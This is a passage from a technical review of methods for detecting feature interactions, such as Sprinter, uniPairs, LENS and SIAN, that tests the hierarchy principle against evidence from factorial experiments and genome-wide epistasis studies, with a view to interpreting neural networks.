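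They also ran complete searches, with a penalised regression after the screen. In the last design, iFORT and iFORM had a median squared prediction error of 20.30, no better than always predicting the average, since the variance of the response is 9 + 9 + 2.25 = 20.25. The median error was 22.86 for RAMP and 3.11 for interaction pursuit, compared with 2.27 for a regression given the correct terms. Interaction pursuit's error was far larger in the runs where the screen had dropped a pair.

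This method does not work for masks. The square of a feature coded as −1 or +1 is always 1, so it has no correlation with anything, and the square of a feature coded as 0 or 1 is the feature itself. An analyst who can query the network can instead estimate total influence by switching features on and off.

The two approaches are also least suited to interactions spread over many variables, as Yu, Bien and Tibshirani (2019) point out for interaction pursuit in *Reluctant Interaction Modeling*.

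### Scanning every pair

Yu and colleagues avoid discarding variables at all. Their method, Sprinter, works in three steps:

1. Fit the response with a lasso on main effects, optionally adding each variable's square, and compute the residual, the part left unexplained.
2. Compute the correlation of every pairwise product with the residual, and keep the products with the largest correlations.
3. Fit a final lasso to all main effects and the products kept in step 2.

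The method selects a main effect over an interaction when both explain the response equally well. Suppose one column of a table records whether a person has a mortgage and another whether the person has any loan. Everyone with a mortgage has a loan, so the product of the columns equals the mortgage column, and a formula can use that column instead of the product. This rule is weaker than the hierarchy principle, because an interaction that no combination of main effects can reproduce can still be selected even if neither of its variables has a main effect.

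Fitting main effects first is much less risky here than in a two-stage search. The first stage only has to predict the main-effects part of the response accurately, not identify the right variables, because a variable it misses can still enter through a product. The proof also doesn't need the symmetric distribution that Hao and Zhang require. But interactions still act as noise in the first stage, so stronger interactions raise the level above which the theorem guarantees that the scan keeps a product.

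In simulations with 100 observations of 400 correlated normal variables, Yu and colleagues planted six interactions in separate settings with weak hierarchy, no hierarchy and no main effects. Sprinter generally predicted new data better than RAMP, interaction pursuit and a lasso on all pairs. It did less well when the response contained only main effects, because the 400 irrelevant squared terms in its first step somewhat hurt its predictions. Yu and colleagues report prediction error but not recall, so we can't tell from these results how many of the planted pairs Sprinter found.

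The scan is fast because it computes each product once and then discards it unless its correlation is among the largest. With 2,000 variables, Sprinter was about 100 times faster than the all-pairs lasso. It handled 140,000 variables, or about 10 billion pairs, in under seven hours on one processor, including cross-validation. For a network, step 2 corresponds to estimating all pair coefficients from shared random masks, and these running times suggest that the arithmetic stays manageable with far more than 500 features.

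uniPairs, from Echarghaoui and Tibshirani, also scans all pairs but adjusts each one only for its own two variables. For every pair it fits a small regression of Y on Xⱼ, Xₖ and XⱼXₖ and computes a p-value for the product. It then sorts the p-values and looks for a large gap between neighbours on a logarithmic scale. Pairs below the gap go into a final regression with the main effects. One version of the rule always keeps at least one pair. A stricter version compares the gap with what would be expected from pure chance and can keep none.

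With independent normal variables and unlimited data, the small regression recovers the true interaction coefficient. This fails when the variables are correlated. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani analyze a case where all variables have the same correlation ρ and only one pair interacts, with coefficient γ. Every other pair also has a nonzero coefficient in its small regression. At ρ = 0.5, this coefficient is 0.6γ for pairs that share one variable with the true pair and 0.4γ for pairs that share none. Independent random masks would avoid this problem.

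The simulations tested uniPairs on five structures, from weak hierarchy to interactions only, with 100 to 1,000 observations of 80 to 400 variables. Structures with interactions had six of them. If there were also main effects, the interactions' combined signal was rescaled to have the same variance as the main effects' signal. Averages over all settings follow.

| Method | Interactions found | Reported interactions that were false | Interactions reported | R² on new data |
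|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glinternet | 49% | 71% | 6,158 | 0.35 |
| Sprinter | 6% | 91% | 20 | 0.34 |
| uniPairs, always keeps a pair | 20% | 60% | 4 | 0.30 |
| uniPairs, stricter rule | 19% | 20% | 5 | 0.30 |

Sprinter found one in seventeen of the planted interactions yet predicted almost as well as Glinternet, which found half. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right interactions, including in Sprinter's own simulations. Glinternet's higher recall is not very informative either, because it reported thousands of pairs when at most six were real.

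In the setting with 300 observations of 400 variables, the overall recall of uniPairs was similar across the five structures, as one would hope for a method that doesn't rely on hierarchy. However, the study included no method that discards variables by their main effects, and 20 per cent recall is low under any structure. These problems are difficult even without a screen, since many settings have more variables than observations and at least as much noise as signal.

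### The F1 to F10 functions

Research on interactions in fitted models relies heavily on ten test functions that Tsang, Cheng and Liu introduced in 2017 with Neural Interaction Detection (NID). NID scores interactions using a network's weights. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, it multiplies the smaller of two features' absolute weights by a bound on how strongly that neuron can affect the output. The pair's score is the sum of these products over the neurons, so a pair can score highly even if neither feature has a main effect.

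The functions, F1 to F10, each combine several terms in up to ten features. If every pair inside a larger term counts as an interaction, they contain 104 true pairs. Whether they can expose the weakness of main-effect-first screening depends on the range of the inputs. The original tests drew the inputs of F2 to F10 from −1 to 1, while a later version draws them from 0 to 1. The critical terms are these:

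| Term | Features with a main effect, inputs from −1 to 1 | Features with a main effect, inputs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ in F8 | neither | both |
| tanh(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄) · √abs(x₅) in F9 | x₅ only, through another term | all five |
| x₉x₁₀ in F9 | x₁₀ only, through another term | both, though x₁₀ has almost no slope |
| x₈x₉x₁₀ in F5 | none | all three |
| exp(abs(x₁ − x₂)) in F3 | both, without a slope | both, though x₁ has no slope |

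On the original range, three pairs are pure interactions: x₁x₂ in F8, and x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in F9. On the range from 0 to 1 there are none, and every interacting feature has a main effect. The reason is the same as for recoding a variable:

x₁x₂ = (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼.

The first product is the centred interaction. Each of the two main effects has a standard deviation 1.7 times that of the interaction, so a screen would detect the features long before it could measure the pair. A screen that tests for a slope could miss only two features: x₁ in F3, whose average effect is U-shaped, as in Turlach's example, and x₁₀ in F9, whose slope is just 0.02 because two terms nearly cancel.

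A method's score on the later version is therefore very weak evidence of how well it handles missing main effects. Main-effect-first screening could do well on all ten functions and still fail on x₁x₂ when both inputs are centred on zero.

### Testing whether a second model learns the same interaction

Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, use the later version of these functions, together with designs that do include pure interactions. Their method, LENS, addresses the problem that a trained model contains accidental patterns from its particular sample. It asks whether a second model, trained on different data, learns the same interaction:

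1. Split the data into three parts, and train one model on the first part and another of the same kind on the second.
2. For a pair of features, choose a grid of values for each. Set the two features to every combination of values, leave the other features as they are in real rows of data, and average the first model's predictions.
3. From each cell of the resulting table, subtract its row average and column average and add the overall average. What remains is the interaction, and its strength is the root mean square of the cells.
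4. Build the same kind of table for the second model, with the third part of the data supplying the other features, and measure how much of the first table's pattern it reproduces.
5. Keep the pair if the reproduced strength is significantly above a minimum, with one statistical correction for testing many pairs.

Multiplying the two models' tables cell by cell cancels accidental patterns, because these don't line up on average between independently trained models. Systematic errors of the learning algorithm remain, since both models make them, so the reproduced strength must exceed three limits: a quarter of the pair's own strength in the first model, a quarter of the typical strength across pairs, and 2 per cent of the standard deviation of the predictions.

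The evaluation covers 16 designs. Ten are F1 to F10, four use normal features chosen for the study, and two are used only to compare rankings. The models are XGBoost, which sums the predictions of many small decision trees, and a neural network with four hidden layers. In the main tests, each design has 20,000 rows, so each model trains on about 6,700 rows.

The most relevant design for main-effect-first screening contains 1.5x₀x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.75x₄x₅, plus main effects of x₆, x₇ and x₈. The features are normal with mean zero, so all three interactions are pure. With 50 features (1,225 pairs), LENS with XGBoost returned exactly these three pairs in 19 of 20 runs and included one false pair as well in the other run. With the neural network, LENS returned exactly the three correct pairs in all 60 runs with 10, 30 or 50 features.

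An ordinary network and a tree ensemble therefore both reliably learned interactions without main effects from a moderate amount of data. Learning theory had suggested that networks can do this. The planted interactions were strong, however, moving predictions by a median of 24 per cent of their standard deviation. A main-effects screen applied to a model that had learned this formula would test only pairs among x₆, x₇ and x₈, and would miss all three planted pairs.

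The main competitor, DIAMOND, uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that imitate how the features vary together but have no connection with the response. The model trains on both the features and their knockoffs, and a real pair counts as an interaction only if its score stands out from those of pairs involving knockoffs. On the design with three pure interactions and 50 features, DIAMOND with XGBoost found 93 per cent of the true pairs, and 18 per cent of the pairs it reported were false.

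Gao and Sun report that, on F1 to F10, LENS with XGBoost recovered 91 per cent of the material interactions and DIAMOND recovered 45 per cent. An interaction is material if its strength is at least 2 per cent of the function's standard deviation, as it is for 64 of the 104 pairs. This cutoff favours LENS because it equals one of the limits built into the method. Over all 104 pairs, LENS recovered 62 per cent and DIAMOND 31 per cent, so the ratio is still about two to one. LENS reported no false pairs on these functions, while 7 per cent of the pairs DIAMOND reported were false.

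Many of the pairs below the cutoff exist only because the benchmark splits larger terms into pairs. Two have no interaction on this range. For example, the term abs(x₆ + x₇) in F5 equals x₆ + x₇ when both inputs are positive.

Interactions are harder to screen for when features are correlated. In one design, x₀ and x₁ interact, and x₂ and x₃ are noisy copies of them with a correlation of 0.9. LENS with XGBoost usually returned the true pair and two pairs that involved copies. Gao and Sun regard the additional pairs as correct reports about the model, because both trained models used the copies to compute part of the interaction. With the neural network, LENS returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs.

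The method makes about 1.7 billion predictions for 50 features, which takes four minutes on a graphics card for models this small. The same number of calls to a language model, at one second each, would take 54 years. The method also averages over the other features. Like an average over masks, it therefore misses a pair whose interaction changes sign with a third feature and cancels out in the average.

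Gao and Sun also applied LENS to real data, where recall is unknown but they could test whether the selected pairs improved predictions. On 678,013 French motor insurance policies, LENS kept 12 of 36 pairs on average. Adding these to a model of main effects gave 90 per cent of the improvement from adding all 36. In one split, the model with the selected pairs reproduced 78 per cent of the strongest pattern, between a car's age and its brand, but only 3 per cent of the fifth strongest, between age and region. On two sets of credit data, LENS kept an average of two of 253 pairs in one and five in the other, and adding all 253 made predictions worse than adding none.

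### Why Friedman's H² can reverse a ranking

LENS ranks pairs by the strength of the interaction alone. A widely used alternative, Friedman's H², divides by the total variation in the pair's table. If Δ is the squared strength of the interaction and M the variance due to the two main effects, then

H² = Δ / (M + Δ).

This is the share of the pair's joint effect that is not additive. It is a sensible answer to a question about one pair, but it ignores how large the joint effect is. Gao and Sun give an example with independent features that are −1 or +1:

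f = 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄.

For the pair x₁ and x₂, Δ = 1 and M = 100, so H² = 1/101. For x₃ and x₄, Δ = ε² and M = 0, so H² = 1 however small ε is. A negligible interaction ranks above one that matters. In general, if pair u has a stronger interaction than pair v, H² ranks v higher exactly when

Mᵤ/Δᵤ > Mᵥ/Δᵥ.

Real interactions therefore rank lower by H² when the features have strong main effects. Main-effect-first screening has the opposite bias, since it favours pairs with large main effects and cannot detect pairs without them.

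Gao and Sun ranked feature pairs for twelve functions with known interactions, using the same XGBoost models for both measures. True pairs made up 88 per cent of the top 15 when ranked by unnormalised strength and 48 per cent when ranked by H². In one run on F4, the ten true pairs had the ten greatest strengths out of 435, but only five of them were in the top 15 by H². The other ten pairs in that top 15 consisted of features that do not appear in the formula, and their squared strengths were at least 10,000 times smaller than that of the weakest true pair.

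Across the runs examined, 88 per cent of the false pairs in the top 15 ranked by H² joined two irrelevant features. Screening out features without main effects before computing H² would probably remove most of these pairs, so in a simulation that obeys hierarchy the screen would look like a clear improvement. Ranking by unnormalised strength solves the same problem without losing pure interactions. A fair test should therefore compare screening with a score that doesn't have this problem.

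### Interactions in models trained on additive data

A fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair, as Gao and Sun emphasise, even when the data contain none. Some of this is sampling noise, but some of it recurs in every model of the same kind. They illustrate the second source with the response ax₁ + bx₂, where both features are −1 or +1, and a decision tree that is allowed only three final groups. The tree splits on x₁ first, and then splits on x₂ only where x₁ = 1. Its prediction is

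ax₁ + (b/2)x₂ + (b/2)x₁x₂,

which contains an interaction that is absent from the data. A tree with a fourth group would represent the response exactly.

To see how common such patterns are, Gao and Sun trained models on data with main effects only and removed the requirement that an interaction reach 2 per cent of the spread of predictions. With the neural network, LENS then kept about a third of all pairs at each size (averages of 16 of 45, 146 of 435 and 403 of 1,225). The second model had reproduced all of these patterns, but their median strength was 0.16 per cent of the spread. With the requirement restored, LENS returned no pairs from the network when the features were independent.

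An interaction of this kind is an error for someone studying the data, but it is part of the function the network computes. When the goal is to explain the network, interaction attribution should in principle report it if it is large enough to matter. The number of nonzero interactions is a poor measure of how sparse a network's interactions are, because nearly all of them may be nonzero but negligible.

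Screening by main effects does not prevent false interactions. DIAMOND with XGBoost reported at least one false pair in 90 per cent of runs on additive data with 50 features, and both features had main effects in 96 per cent of the false pairs. The model had represented a little of each main effect as an interaction between the two features. A screen would keep those features, so an analyst who uses one still needs to set a minimum interaction strength in the second stage.

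## The record of factorial experiments and genetics

A researcher who designs a simulation decides how often interactions come with main effects, but the hierarchy principle is a claim about real systems. *STAR* (2017) traces the principle to the statistician Yates's 1937 work on factorial experiments. In a two-level factorial experiment, a researcher sets each factor, such as a temperature or the dose of a chemical, to a low or a high level and measures the response to every combination. Factors correspond to features, and combinations correspond to masks. Random masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2 therefore estimate the same quantity as a main effect averaged over all combinations.

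### Active effects in published experiments

Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006), in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, reanalysed 46 published experiments with 113 measured responses. According to Weese, Ockuly and colleagues, in *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, they found 41 per cent of main effects and 11 per cent of two-factor interactions to be active, meaning large enough to pass a statistical test. The median main effect was about four times the size of the median interaction. The chance that an interaction was active depended strongly on its parents, the main effects of its two factors:

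| Active parents | Chance that the interaction is active |
|---|---|
| both | 33% |
| one | 4.5% |
| neither | 0.48% |

In *An Easy-to-Implement Hierarchical Standardization for Variable Selection Under Strong Heredity Constraint*, Chen, Li and Wang (2020) cite these three rates as empirical support for hierarchy, but describe the 113 responses as 113 experimental designs. This overstates the evidence, because responses measured in the same experiment share their factors and may behave alike.

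The 11 per cent figure also depends on the test, which compares each effect with the median size of all effects in the same experiment and so relies on most effects being negligible. In a system with many interactions of equal size, those interactions would raise the median, and the test would count none of them as active.

### The probability that screening needs

The figure of 33 per cent is the chance of an interaction, given two active parents. An analyst about to discard features needs the reverse: given an active interaction, the chance that both its parents are active. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

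P(both parents active | interaction active) = P(interaction active | both parents active) · P(both parents active) / P(interaction active)

If the two main effects in a pair are active independently of each other, each with probability 0.41, the published rates give the following.

| Active parents | Share of all pairs | Chance of an active interaction | Product | Share of active interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
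| both | 0.41² = 0.168 | 0.33 | 0.055 | 70% |
| one | 2 · 0.41 · 0.59 = 0.484 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 28% |
| neither | 0.59² = 0.348 | 0.0048 | 0.002 | 2% |
| total | 1 | | 0.079 | 100% |

A first stage that detected every active main effect would keep 70 per cent of the active interactions under strong hierarchy and 98 per cent under weak hierarchy.

The total of 7.9 per cent is lower than the 11 per cent that Li and colleagues observed, so the assumption of independence is probably wrong. Active main effects may cluster in the same experiments, in which case more pairs would have two active parents. If 29.5 per cent of pairs did, the total would be 11 per cent and the share of active interactions with two active parents would rise to 89 per cent.

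Weese and colleagues directly measured the reverse probability, which is how often an active interaction has active parents. They drew 134 papers at random from a much larger set of search results, which gave 263 responses. The experiments used response surface designs, which test each factor at more levels so that researchers can also estimate squared terms. Both parents were active for 65 per cent of active interactions, one parent for 30 per cent and neither for 5 per cent. After a correction for multiple testing, the shares were 69, 25 and 6 per cent. The standard errors are between 3 and 6 percentage points, so the 65 per cent agrees with the calculation under independence and is harder to reconcile with the 89 per cent.

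Some of that agreement with the principle would arise by chance. In this sample 58 per cent of main effects were active, so about 34 per cent of pairs would have two active parents even if interactions occurred independently of main effects. Among active interactions the observed figure was 65 per cent, roughly double that. Hierarchy is a real tendency in these experiments, but a first stage that follows its strong form would still miss about a third of the active interactions.

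It could lose far more where main effects are rarer. Suppose that an input has 500 features, that 40 of them have active main effects, and that the three rates of Li and colleagues apply unchanged:

- The 780 pairs with two active parents contain 780 · 0.33 = 257 active interactions.
- The 18,400 pairs with one active parent contain 18,400 · 0.045 = 828.
- The 105,570 pairs with none contain 105,570 · 0.0048 = 507.

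Screening would then find 16 per cent of the active interactions under strong hierarchy and 68 per cent under weak hierarchy. Interactions are still about 70 times as likely between two active features as between two inactive ones, but there are so many inactive pairs that they contain more interactions in total. The often-cited 33 per cent is compatible with a good screen or a very poor one, depending on how many features have main effects.

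### Selection and curvature

The experiments in these collections are not a random sample of systems. Researchers choose factors that they expect to matter, and all 134 papers studied between two and seven factors. Forty-eight of the papers mention an earlier screening experiment. If that experiment tested for main effects, it may already have removed factors that act only through interactions, and the published data would then make the hierarchy principle look more reliable than it is. Weese and colleagues also warn that experiments without interesting results may never be published.

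Formulas fitted by assuming the principle add no evidence for it. *STAR* reanalyses a drug experiment with viral load as the response, treating interactions as a layer below main effects. The resulting formula contains three interactions and every main effect, so any interaction in it would have satisfied the principle. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), a recent method for choosing experiments, allows an interaction only if both of its parent main effects are active, and calls this a modelling assumption.

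Squared terms obey hierarchy less often than the data on interactions might suggest, since 27 per cent of the active ones had no active main effect. In one experiment on producing the enzyme lipase, salt had a main effect of 0.016 (p = 0.87) and a squared term of −0.414 (p = 0.004). Too much salt and too little both reduced the yield, as in Turlach's example of a variable with a flat average slope. This is to be expected because such experiments often aim to find an optimum, and the average slope vanishes when the range is centred on the optimum.

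A first stage can use these squares. At the rates Weese and colleagues report, keeping a factor if its main effect or its square is active would retain both factors in 82 per cent of active interactions, compared with 65 per cent using main effects alone. An analyst can do the same for a numeric column in a table, but not for masked features.

### Exhaustive and two-stage search across the genome

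Geneticists have compared the search strategies themselves. A genome-wide study records hundreds of thousands of markers, positions (or loci) where people's DNA commonly differs. Each person has two copies of every locus and so carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. Geneticists call interactions between loci epistasis, and they call a main effect a marginal effect. The two comparisons below use simulated traits, because no one has a complete list of the interacting loci behind a real disease.

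Marchini, Donnelly and Cardon (2005), in *Genome-wide strategies for detecting multiple loci that influence complex diseases*, placed one pair of disease loci among 300,000 markers. They used three models of disease risk, two of them with explicit interactions, and 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 patients with an equal number of healthy controls. They compared testing single loci, testing all 45 billion pairs, and a two-stage strategy that tested pairs only among markers with a single-locus p-value below 0.10. In many settings, both pair searches had more power than testing loci singly, even after correction for the number of tests. Testing all pairs took about 33 hours on a ten-node cluster for 1,000 patients and 1,000 controls.

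Screening cut the number of pairs a hundredfold but hardly improved on exhaustive search, because it barely lowered the effective significance threshold. The test statistic for a pair measures how much better the data fit a model with a separate risk for each of the nine genotype combinations than a model in which neither locus matters. These settings imply that the statistic must exceed 73.2 when all 45 billion pairs are tested, and 63.2 when only the 450 million pairs expected after screening are tested. But markers that pass stage one have already shown some association, so Marchini and colleagues subtract 9.2 from the statistic of every surviving pair, which raises the effective threshold to 72.4. They call this correction conservative and expect a better one to increase power.

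The design of this comparison also favoured screening in one respect. Marchini and colleagues fixed the marginal effects at odds ratios of 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 before working out the interactions that would produce them, so both disease loci always had a main effect. They recommend a two-stage search with a lenient first stage as a useful compromise.

Evans, Marchini and colleagues (2006) removed that restriction in *Two-Stage Two-Locus Models in Genome-Wide Association*. They simulated a measured trait, such as height, under 51 models: one purely additive, and the 50 distinct ways of assigning a high or low average to the nine genotype combinations. The two loci together always accounted for 5 per cent of the trait's variance, and their variant frequencies ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The simulations used 100,000 markers and up to 1,500 people. With 1,500 people, exhaustive search reached about 80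 per cent power in some settings.

Evans and colleagues tested both forms of screening, with first-stage thresholds from 0.5 down to 0.0001. Requiring both loci to pass reduced power across most variant frequencies, more so at stricter thresholds, and gave a slight gain in only a small part of the range. Requiring one locus to pass, as in weak hierarchy, reduced power less but did not increase it overall. They conclude that exhaustive search is preferable wherever it is practical. Since they use the same kind of correction as the earlier study, some of the lost power may come from the test and not from discarded loci.

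The rest depends on how much of the genetic variance remains in the marginal effects. In one of their models, the trait is raised only in people who carry at least one copy of a variant at both loci, which is the AND function. If a share c of people are carriers at each locus, the interaction accounts for

(1 − c)/(1 + c)

of the genetic variance. This is 14 per cent for variants with a frequency of 0.5, where three quarters of people are carriers, and 68 per cent for a frequency of 0.1, where 19 per cent are. The biological mechanism is identical in both cases. Variant frequency plays the part that masking probability plays for a network, except that a geneticist has to accept the frequencies found in the population.

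Two-stage search lost most clearly on an XOR model, in which the trait is raised if a person has two different copies at exactly one of the two loci. At a variant frequency of 0.5, half of all people have two different copies at each locus, and both marginal effects are zero. When the two variants are equally frequent, at any frequency from 0.3 to 0.7, the interaction still accounts for at least 95 per cent of the genetic variance. A locus without a marginal effect passes a p-value threshold of 0.5 only half the time, so even this very lenient first stage keeps both loci in 25 per cent of cases and at least one in 75 per cent. At a threshold of 0.1, the figures are 1 and 19 per cent.

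Ionita and Man (2006), in *Optimal two-stage strategy for detecting interacting genes in complex diseases*, also found the weak form more robust and generally more powerful than the strong one. Its advantage was greatest when one locus was easy to detect and the other had a weak marginal effect but a strong interaction. A search over single loci, however, has the advantage of considering far fewer candidates, so true loci that do have marginal effects are more likely to rank near the top, as *Statistical Power of Model Selection Strategies for Genome-Wide Association Studies* explains.

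A first stage can discard almost all pairs before they are tested. Niu, Zhang and Sha (2009), in *Application of seventeen two-locus models*, reduced 531,689 markers for rheumatoid arthritis to the 500 with the lowest p-values and tested all 124,750 pairs among those, out of about 141 billion possible pairs. One pair was significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.045. Both of its loci had strong single-locus associations, but the first stage had excluded markers without them.

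### Pure epistasis

Culverhouse, Suarez and colleagues (2002), in *A perspective on epistasis*, describe a large class of models in which loci affect disease only in combination. Tests of individual loci have no power against this pure epistasis. *An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* gives a pattern of risks that serves as an example. If both variants have a frequency of 0.5 and 1 per cent of people have the disease, the risks are:

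| | BB | Bb | bb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Aa | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| aa | 4% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Average | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The averages weight the three genotypes by their population shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A person's risk ranges from 0 to 4 per cent, but knowing only one genotype does not help predict it.

This pattern depends on the frequency of variant B. If that frequency rises to 0.6, the average risks for AA, Aa and aa become 0.64, 0.96 and 1.44 per cent, and locus A acquires a marginal effect although its biology has not changed. When Marchini and colleagues simulated studies of two populations with different variant frequencies, one study often detected a locus that the other missed. They suggest that this may partly explain why genetic associations often fail to replicate.

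It is unclear how common pure or nearly pure epistasis is in nature. Evans and colleagues cite 18 studies of people and animals that reported interacting loci with little or no marginal effect. *Penalized Interaction Estimation for Ultrahigh Dimensional Quadratic Regression* (2019) cites a warning by the geneticist Cordell that methods based on hierarchy may miss such cases. But *Considerations in the search for epistasis*, a more recent review, treats interactions as only one possible explanation for the heritability that known loci don't explain. Another is that studies have been too small to find all the loci that act individually. The lack of confirmed pure interactions is weak evidence against them as long as most searches begin with single loci.

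### What carries over to networks

The rates from factorial experiments are not estimates for a trained network, because an engineer picks a handful of factors that seem relevant, while an analyst of a text classifier has to consider every word, including hundreds that may have almost no main effect. As the calculation with 500 features shows, this difference can reduce the share of interactions a screen retains from 70 to 16 per cent even if every conditional rate stays the same.

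Noise also differs between these experiments and neural networks. The experiments in Weese and colleagues' sample had a median of 20 runs per response, so some parents counted as inactive probably have real effects that the experiments were too small to detect. In a deterministic network, an analyst can detect such weak effects by adding masks.

The quantities to measure on networks are the reverse probability and the share of features that have main effects. On short inputs, an analyst can obtain both by evaluating every mask, finding the large interactions without a screen, and checking whether their parents have main effects. Both figures hold only for the masking probability used.

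## Hierarchical search on networks trained on tables of data

Tables of data usually have few columns, so an analyst can thoroughly search a network trained on one. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, applied the hierarchy principle to such networks more directly than any work discussed so far. They wanted to build an additive model, which is a sum of small networks that each take only one or a few features as input, so that a person can plot each network. With 30 features, such a model could contain 30 single-feature networks, 435 for pairs and many more for larger sets. Enouen and Liu therefore train an ordinary network first, search it for interactions, and build the additive model only from the sets of features that the search finds. They call the result a Sparse Interaction Additive Network (SIAN).

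### How Archipelago scores a pair

The search scores sets of features with Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) developed in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* to explain single predictions. Archipelago compares a row of the table with a baseline, a neutral reference input such as all zeros. To score a pair, it switches the two features between their values in the row and in the baseline, holds the others fixed and takes the four-call difference of the outputs. It then divides by the distance each feature moved and squares the result.

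Suppose a network predicts hourly bicycle rentals, the row describes 8 a.m. on a work day, and the baseline is 2 p.m. on a day off. The numbers are invented.

| | Work day | Day off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 400 | 100 |
| 2 p.m. | 200 | 500 |

The difference is 400 − 100 − 200 + 500 = 600. If each switch counts as a distance of 1, the score is 600² = 360,000.

When there are features besides the pair being scored, an exact score would average over every combination of their row and baseline values. Archipelago uses only two combinations, one with all the other features at their values in the row and one with all of them at the baseline. Tsang and colleagues justify this by assuming that values from the row and values from the baseline do not combine into interactions of more than three features.

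Using two contexts can work better than averaging over random masks. Tsang and colleagues tested Archipelago on a function containing two overlapping AND terms, each with 20 features. A pair of features within a term affects that term only when the other 18 are all present, which happens in one in 262,144 random masks. Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, while the four other methods that could handle this function did little better than chance. However, they chose test functions whose interactions are visible in the two contexts.

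### The selection algorithm

The score for a single feature works the same way: it is the squared change in the output when that feature switches, averaged over the two contexts. The search has two thresholds, θ for the score of a set and τ for the share of its subsets that must have passed:

1. Train an ordinary network on the table.
2. Score every single feature on each row of a validation set, and average over the rows.
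3. Keep the features whose average score exceeds θ.
4. Admit a pair as a candidate if more than a share τ of its two features passed. Score the candidates and keep those above θ.
5. Admit a triple if more than a share τ of its three pairs passed, and continue in the same way up to a chosen maximum size.
6. Train an additive model with one small network for each set that passed.

Enouen and Liu set τ to 0.5 throughout. Since the share must exceed τ, a pair needs both of its features, a condition called strong hierarchy. A triple needs two of its three pairs, and a set of five needs three of its five four-feature subsets.

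### Why strong hierarchy holds by definition

For smooth functions, Enouen and Liu define the strength of an interaction as the average squared mixed derivative. For a pair this is

ω(i, j) = E[(∂²f / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)²],

and for a single feature it is ω(i) = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]. If ω(i) is zero, the slope of f with respect to xᵢ is zero everywhere. Differentiating that slope with respect to xⱼ then also gives zero, so ω(i, j) is zero for every j. An interaction with positive strength therefore always involves two features with positive strength.

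This is true of every smooth function, so it provides no evidence about networks. The first stage measures more than a main effect, because it squares the slopes before averaging them. In the rentals example, a work day adds 300 rentals at 8 a.m. and removes 300 at 2 p.m. The work day's main effect averages zero, but its score is (300² + 300²)/2 = 90,000.

An example in the paper's appendix helps to separate the two quantities. Let f = 1 + x + xy, with x and y independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Enouen and Liu show that y has no main effect. Their definition of strength nevertheless gives:

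| Set | Average derivative | Strength (average squared derivative) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 4/3 |
| y | 0 | 1/3 |
| x and y | 1 | 1 |

A first stage based on averaged main effects would discard y no matter how much data it had. SIAN keeps y if θ is below 1/3. But if θ is between 1/3 and 1, SIAN discards y and misses the pair, even though the pair's strength exceeds θ. This happens because strong hierarchy guarantees only that y has nonzero strength, while SIAN requires that strength to exceed θ.

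For features coded as −1 or +1, the appendix proves a stronger result. With suitable scaling and exact averages over all contexts, a set's score is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of that set and every larger set containing it. For a single feature, this is its total influence. A pair therefore never scores higher than either of its features, so using the same threshold for features and pairs never discards a feature whose pair would have passed. This result depends on the scaling. In the rentals example, with distances of 1, the pair scores four times as high as the work-day feature.

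The appendix also proves that, with exact scores, the algorithm returns every set with a nonzero coefficient and all subsets of those sets. For the function x₁x₂x₃, it returns the triple, its three pairs and the three single features, although only the triple has a nonzero coefficient. The extra sets make the additive model larger but don't cause it to miss any interactions.

These guarantees do not extend to the two contexts that Archipelago uses. Feature A from the earlier example, whose effects through B and C cancel, scores zero because switching it changes nothing in either context. The pair A and B still scores 1, which violates strong hierarchy under the approximate score. In a table with numeric columns, averaging over many validation rows reduces the risk, because the two effects would have to cancel in every row.

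### Results on seven tables

Enouen and Liu tested the method on tables with 8 to 90 features. Five of the tasks involve predicting a number, and for these the table below gives the mean squared error, so lower is better. MIMIC-III (deaths in hospital) and Higgs (particle collisions) are classification tasks, and for these it gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

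| Data set | Features | Single features only | Sets up to 2 | Sets up to 3 | Sets up to 5 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances Energy | 30 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bike Sharing | 13 | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine Quality | 12 | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Song Year | 90 | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
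| MIMIC-III | 30 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Higgs | 28 | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

On five of the seven tables, at least one SIAN predicts better than the full network. For MIMIC-III, the SIAN with pairs uses only 45 of the 465 possible one- and two-feature terms. On Appliances Energy, the model without interactions predicts best.

Interactions matter most on Bike Sharing. The four highest-scoring feature sets are hour, hour with work day, work day, and temperature. Two learned terms, one for hour and work day together and one for temperature, explain 84 per cent of the variance. On work days demand peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while on weekends and holidays it is steady through the afternoon. The term for hour and work day contains the whole daily curve for each type of day, so the 84 per cent includes the main effects of those two features as well as their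 interaction.

This result doesn't show whether main-effect-first screening would have found the pair. Work day has the third-highest score, but that score includes its interaction with hour. If work days and days off had similar average demand, the averaged main effect of work day would be small, but its score could still be large.

The full network's error on Bike Sharing is almost as high as the single-feature model's, yet a search through such a network found the pair that reduced the error by two thirds. A network may therefore contain a useful interaction even if its predictions are poor.

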